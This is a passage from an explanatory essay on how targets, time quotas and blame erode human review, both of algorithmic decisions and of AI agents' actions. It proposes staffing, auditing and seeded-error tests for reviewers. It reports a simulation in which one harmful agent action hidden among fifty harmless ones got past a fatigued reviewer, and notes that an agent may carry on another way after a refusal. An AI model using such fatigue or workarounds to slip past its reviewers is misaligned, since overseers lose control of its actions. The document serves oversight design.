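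Under Amazon's reported rule, an engineer needs a signature to accept an agent's work, whereas the customs officer in the earlier example needed one to disagree with the algorithm. If changes she writes by hand don't need a signature, the engineer has a reason to reject the agent's version, or to use it and not mention that an agent helped her. The rule may catch mistakes, but only if the senior engineers have time to read what they sign. Otherwise they will approve work without reading it, like the people who click "allow".

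In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud computing business failed after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes, according to the Financial Times. Amazon has called this a "user error", which places the fault with the person who approved the action. Green fears this outcome when organizations have a human review the work of a faulty tool. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% of developers worried that others would hold them responsible for code they did not fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

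Blame for bad approvals differs from a penalty for overrides. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, it would make a reviewer more willing to refuse, which might offset some of the pressure to keep going. But this helps only if the developer has time to find out what she is approving.

### Pressure to use AI at work

Fortune also reported that companies were pressing engineers to produce more and more AI-written code, often without adequate checks. One developer told Wu and colleagues that the AI added so many lines per change that it made more work than it saved, but said "we are very pressured to use it".

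A target for AI use could act as an adherence target. Suppose an employer wants agents to write at least 80% of the code that each developer delivers. One developer is about to deliver 4,000 lines for the month, and the agent wrote 3,300 of them, or 82.5%. She notices that a 400-line change from the agent is needlessly complicated and replaces it with 100 lines of her own. Her improvement to the code makes her miss the target, because the agent's share falls to 2,900 lines out of 3,700, or 78%.

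Raising an output quota because of AI would work like the time limits that Cigna's former doctors described. A developer who had to finish ten changes a week instead of five would have half as long for each. The agent might save her that much time writing the code, but she would have to read it, test it and, if necessary, send it back in the time that remained.

None of these surveys and news reports describes an employer punishing a worker for refusing an agent's action. The comparison with naviHealth and Cigna is an inference from similar incentives, and pressure to use an agent differs from pressure to approve everything it proposes. Such punishment would also be hard to prove without a record of what the worker refused and why. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

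## What the cases share, and what oversight of AI agents requires

The table shows who put pressure on reviewers in each case, how good the evidence is, and whether anyone has measured the effect on decisions.

| Case | Form of pressure | Who set it | Evidence of pressure | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naviHealth | Adherence target of 3%, then 1% | Managers | STAT's account of internal documents, and former employees; UnitedHealth denies punishing deviation | None published |
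| Cigna, ordinary review | Time quota | Managers | Dashboards, emails and one improvement plan; Cigna disputes what they mean | None published |
| Allegheny County | One-sided justification; the county counts overrides | County officials | The form is documented, a limit on overrides only perceived | Staff overrode a fifth to a third of high-risk flags; the form's effect is unknown |
| Sepsis alerts | Required approval; fear of discipline | Hospitals, according to nurses | Two nurses' accounts and a union survey; one hospital disputes its nurse's account | None published |
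| Malpractice lawsuits | One-sided blame | Juries | Experiments with imaginary cases | More blame for contradicting a correct AI; effect on doctors' decisions unknown |
| Facebook's contractor | Accuracy target of 98% | Cognizant and Facebook | Moderators' accounts in the press | None published |
| X's Community Notes | Score for matching the consensus | The platform | Published rule | Ratings moved towards the consensus, but other things changed at the same time |
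| Polish job centres | Lack of time; fear of supervisors | Job centres | A researcher's account | Clerks changed fewer than 1 profile in 100, for several possible reasons |
| UK Home Office | One-sided justification | The department | Training manuals | None published |
| Coding agents | Deadlines; pressure to use AI | Employers, according to developers | Interviews and surveys | None published |

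Most of these reviewers had the formal right to disagree, but disagreeing took longer or put them at more risk than agreeing. Their employers often tracked how fast they worked or how often they disagreed. Allegheny County is the only place where anyone has published how often reviewers on the job accepted wrong recommendations, and that was possible only because a software fault had shown them the wrong scores.

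### Written rules and perceived ones

The cases differ most in whether the pressure was documented. The Home Office's manuals and Allegheny County's override form are written rules. Cigna's dashboards are also documents, although the company disputes accounts of how it used them.

The evidence about naviHealth is somewhat weaker, because the public knows the targets only through journalists. STAT's *Denied by AI*, a summary of its investigation, calls the 1% figure an "overall target", which fits an average over many patients better than a limit on each stay. In a statement quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, UnitedHealth replied that medical directors do not base denials on "a tool or a performance goal tied to any single quality metric". That leaves open whether the coordinators had such a goal.

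Ross and Herman (2023) found one case in which a doctor clearly saw a prediction. In 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited the estimate when asserting that she no longer qualified for coverage, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". naviHealth says it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. The case shows that a doctor could cite a prediction in their reasoning, but not that the doctor had a target to meet.

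Other penalties may have existed only in reviewers' minds. Allegheny's staff suspected an unannounced limit on overrides, and Polish clerks feared supervisors who may never have punished anyone. A perceived penalty can still change a decision, as it did for the Allegheny screener who felt obliged to recommend an investigation that no rule required. Besides abolishing written penalties, an employer therefore has to tell reviewers how it uses their override rates, and then use them as it said it would.

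### Targets, time and explanations

The requirements below apply lessons from other kinds of review to people who oversee AI agents.

An employer should not set adherence targets for individual reviewers. Amber Lynch says naviHealth set such targets and that she lost her job partly for missing one. A company overseeing an AI agent would make the same mistake if it saw that people approve 97% of the agent's actions and then expected every reviewer to match that rate. Without a target, a manager loses a quick way to spot a reviewer who refuses far too much. The manager can still look into an unusual approval rate, but has to read the reviewer's cases before drawing a conclusion.

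Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also propose removing productivity targets that discourage careful checking, and say that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from approving it. Under that rule, a developer who needs the agent's code to meet a deadline would need a colleague to check it, and a small company may not have one to spare.

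Cigna's dashboard shows why employers should base review time on how long a proper check takes. Even if its handle times were averages, as the company says, they would include every case that a doctor rushed, so they wouldn't show how long a proper check takes. To find that out, an employer can have experienced reviewers check a sample of an agent's actions with no time limit. Suppose they approve 90 actions in four minutes each and refuse 10 in fourteen minutes each. The 100 checks take 500 minutes, an average of five minutes each. If the employer allowed only four minutes per action, the time an approval takes, a reviewer could finish 100 actions on time only by approving them all. Allowing five minutes would raise the cost of review by 25%.

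In Allegheny County and at the Home Office, reviewers had to explain why they disagreed with the algorithm but not why they agreed. Someone who reviews an AI agent's actions should have to explain a sample of her approvals as well as her refusals. The sampling rate matters, because if she has to explain every refusal but only one approval in twenty, a refusal still means twenty times as much writing on average.

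Instead, the software could pick one action in ten at random before she decides, and she would explain her decision on those actions whether she approved or refused them. For the rest, she could refuse by clicking a reason such as "wrong file". A reviewer who checks 72 actions a day would write about seven explanations. At three minutes each, they would take about 20 minutes, enough time to check four more actions. The company would also lose the full reasons for most refusals. If it wants full reasons for refusing the most serious actions, it should also ask for reasons for approving them.

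### Grading, pausing and blame

A content moderator could be marked down for a correct decision because the auditor got it wrong. An employer should therefore never judge an agent's reviewers by how often they agree with the agent. It should judge them by results or by a blind second review, in which another person looks at the same proposed action without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

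Two careful reviewers may disagree about the same action. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions that a coding agent might take. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Real people may differ more or less. When they do disagree, a third person should review the case before either reviewer is judged to have made a mistake.

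Reviewing 5% of decisions a second time adds at least 5% to the workload. AI reviewers would be cheaper, but they tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

The sepsis cases concern who may stop an action. Adam Hart said his patient's treatment changed only after a doctor stepped in. A person reviewing an AI agent should be able to pause its actions without a superior's consent.

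*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists the powers a reviewer needs to oversee an AI agent: stopping the agent, pausing the whole workflow, cutting off the agent's access to tools, undoing actions it has prepared and switching to manual work. A "refuse" button alone gives the reviewer much less control, because the agent may carry on another way. Reviewers with these powers will sometimes stop a harmless action and hold up the people waiting for it.

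Stricter rules make sense where pausing is dangerous. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's records to new servers and has already switched off the old ones. If a reviewer stops it halfway, doctors may be unable to open any records. The hospital could require her to approve the whole sequence before it starts. If she notices a problem later, she would call an engineer on duty, who could stop the move or complete it safely. The hospital has to pay for that engineer, and the call may delay a justified intervention by a few minutes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts the risk of a wrong intervention alongside the risk of doing nothing, and the hospital should weigh both when deciding which steps need this rule.

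Employers also should not discipline a reviewer for a reasonable override that turns out wrong. In the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, an extra loss for such mistakes is enough to make a competent reviewer follow bad advice. Whether an override was reasonable depends on what she could have known at the time. Managers may hold the override itself against her, as they did in the experiment by Kremer and colleagues, so someone who doesn't know the result could judge her file instead. Some careless reviewers will keep their jobs longer, because the employer has to show a pattern of poor decisions rather than one bad outcome.

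Reasonable approvals need the same protection. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment about a drone crash in which overseers who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash. It warns against scapegoating them. A company that gives a reviewer 72 seconds should not blame her for missing something that takes five minutes to find.

### Feedback and records

Allegheny's supervisors rarely got a useful reply to their written explanations. An agent's reviewers should be told what changed in response to their comments, or why nothing did. The employer has to pay engineers to read the comments, but the engineers can answer similar ones together.

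*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a way to record work that people and AI agents share, which would make the comments easier to sort. In one example, a reviewer edits an AI agent's letter to an insurance customer and tags the reason. The record also shows whether she changed the decision or only how the letter explained it. If reviewers keep rewriting explanations of the same policy clause, the agent's template may be unclear, but if they keep changing the decisions, the policy itself may be ambiguous.

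The records should also be open to someone outside the reviewers' line of management, such as an internal auditor or a regulator. UnitedHealth's patients needed a court order to find out how naviHealth evaluated its staff.

A log of approvals can also leave out most of what happened. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology start-up that began requiring approval from someone other than the code's author. Engineers' accounts gave 259 of the 360 approvals after the rule took effect. One engineer explained that an agent read the code first, and the engineer then checked its findings and decided. The platform recorded only "approved". An auditor would need to know about the agent's review, because a person who checks its findings may miss whatever it missed.

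Detailed records have a serious drawback. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long each reviewer takes and how often she disagrees, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data in performance reviews. Reviewers would then have a reason to make their numbers look good, for example by leaving a file open for five minutes without reading it. As a safeguard, the auditor could receive individual records under code numbers while managers see only team totals.

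### Staffing for 1,200 actions a day

Suppose a company's agents propose 1,200 consequential actions a day and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking them all would take 100 hours. The company has four reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on checks, which gives it 24 hours. The reviewers can check 288 actions properly, or all 1,200 in an average of 72 seconds each.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as a formula:

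V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review of each takes, and C is the reviewer time available. Here the reviews need 6,000 minutes (V × L), but reviewers have only 1,440 (C). The company can raise C by hiring more reviewers, or lower V in two ways.

| Choice | What it takes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | 17 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and illness | 13 more salaries |
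| Fewer actions that need approval | People check 288 actions, and fixed rules or an automated check handle the other 912 | Some harmful actions may run without a person seeing them |
| Slower agents | Agents propose no more than 288 actions a day | One day's work takes just over four days |

The company could also combine the choices in the table. Eight reviewers can check 576 actions, so it could exempt 600 low-risk actions and have its agents propose 4% fewer of the others. These choices match the advice of Reid and colleagues, who say a company whose reviewers are over capacity must slow its agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse.

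Hiring 13 people may cost more than the agents save. If it does, this job is too risky or too expensive to give to agents at that speed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work on their own.

Exempting some actions from review works only if the company can tell which ones are risky. Suppose 12 of the 1,200 actions are harmful, and reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions with five minutes per action but only 40% with 72 seconds. If the company's rules put 10 of the 12 among the 288 that people check, reviewers catch eight and four get through. If reviewers rush through all 1,200, about seven get through. But if the rules pick actions no better than chance, only about three of the 12 reach a reviewer and nearly ten get through, which is worse than rushing.

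Turan's simulation also supports sending people fewer actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions and then becomes less reliable with each one. When the reviewer checked all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64%, 42% did. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one harmful action among 50 harmless ones, which worked 40% of the time when 88% of routine actions needed approval and never when 26% did. These results depend on Turan's assumption about how people tire, which no one has checked against real reviewers of agents.

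A manager who tracks only the harmful actions that reviewers report may misread the effect of rushing. In the example, reviewers with five minutes per action would report about ten harmful actions a day, and reviewers with 72 seconds would report about five. The manager would see reports halve and might conclude that the agents had improved.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

The company can find out what the reviewers miss by planting wrong proposals in the queue, such as a command that would delete customer records. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends blocking each test action before it takes effect, so a reviewer who approves it does no harm.

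Suppose the company plants 60 errors over a month and the reviewers catch 30. The catch rate is 50%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.13,

or about 13 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 37% and 63%. With only four reviewers, the real uncertainty is larger, because one person's bad month affects 15 of the results.

A reviewer who refused every proposal would catch all 60 errors. The company therefore also needs to test her on proposals that experts have confirmed are sound, and count how many she refuses.

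The planted errors should include things the agent left out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. People may also miss omissions, since nothing on the screen looks wrong when, for example, an agent deletes a database without backing it up first.

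Airports have long used such tests. Software projects images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real bags, and the screener learns straight away that the image was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the test images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners recognize tests by these signs, the 88% overstates how well they would find a real weapon. A company testing an agent's reviewers can reduce this problem by copying mistakes the agent has actually made.

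Planted errors can also make people more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for rare letters among similar ones. Planting extra targets raised the share of real ones they found from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment. In another, students searched for two letters, and planting extra copies of only one did not help them find the other. If a company plants only dangerous deletions, its reviewers may therefore get better at spotting deletions but not at noticing a payment to the wrong account.

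A test like this could easily become another penalty. Airport screeners who score too low have to retrain and pass an exam before they can return to work. That may be reasonable for bomb detection, but an AI agent's reviewer who feared retraining might reject anything unfamiliar. The company can tell reviewers that it plants errors, show them their own results privately and give managers only the team's catch rate. Individual scores would mean little anyway, because with 15 planted errors per reviewer the margin of error is about 25 percentage points. Time spent on planted errors should count as ordinary work. If someone misses several, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or more training.

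The same test can show what a new quota does. Suppose the company raises the quota and the reviewers then catch 18 of the next 60 errors, or 30%, down from 50%. That 20-point fall is good evidence of a decline, but the true size of the decline could be anywhere from about 3 to 37 points. If they had caught 24, the 10-point fall could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 10 points, the company would need nearly 400 errors in each period.

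The organization should keep the number and difficulty of the planted errors the same before and after the quota changes. If it began planting errors only when the new quota started, reviewers could become more alert, which could hide some of the damage from the quota. It could also keep a randomly chosen half of the reviewers on the old quota for a few months. An update to the agent would then affect both groups, so a difference between them would point to the quota.

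Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how many errors reviewers catch under normal load with how many they catch when given enough time. If a team catches 30 of 60 errors under normal load and 48 with enough time, about 18 of its 30 misses come from hurrying. More time would probably not help with the other 12, but training or better tools might.

### Which measures have been tested

Seeded errors, which are planted to see whether reviewers catch them, have the longest record in real workplaces, though mostly at airports. The closest large test for AI agents is Anthropic's, which measured how often paid testers caught dangerous commands. It did not measure whether planting errors would improve their checking.

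Short training seems to help reviewers only a little. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a trial in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in a scientific paper, and short courses improved this only modestly.

Better displays have mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked an agent's work using a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate, so an employer who measured only speed and confidence would have considered the design a success.

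Rotating reviewers is a plausible idea that still needs a trial. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for open-source projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the earliest tenth to the latest, comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues suspect that habit explains the change, and they suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. But they did not measure the code's quality, so the extra trust may have been justified.

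The child welfare trial by Grimon and Mills did not test what happens when an employer removes a penalty. Researchers have tested requiring a written explanation for only one choice, but no trial described here has tested the remedy, which is to require the same explanation whether reviewers follow or override the algorithm.

Several other requirements, including the power to pause an agent, protection from discipline, answers to feedback and outside access to records, rest on argument. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on a theory that effective overseers need the power to affect the system, enough knowledge, self-control and the intention to do the job well. The theory supports giving reviewers authority and good working conditions, but it does not show how many more errors they would catch. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise finds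 that most work in the field is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

Customers could get some of this evidence before the law requires it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until the EU's delayed rules for high-risk AI apply, only contracts can settle whether human oversight is real. A bank that hires a company to run agents could ask for a minimum review time per action and the right to test reviewers by planting errors in the queue. It could also require the company to repeat this test whenever it changes its reviewers' quotas. The share of planted errors that reviewers caught would give the bank the kind of evidence Green wants government agencies to produce before they rely on human reviewers.
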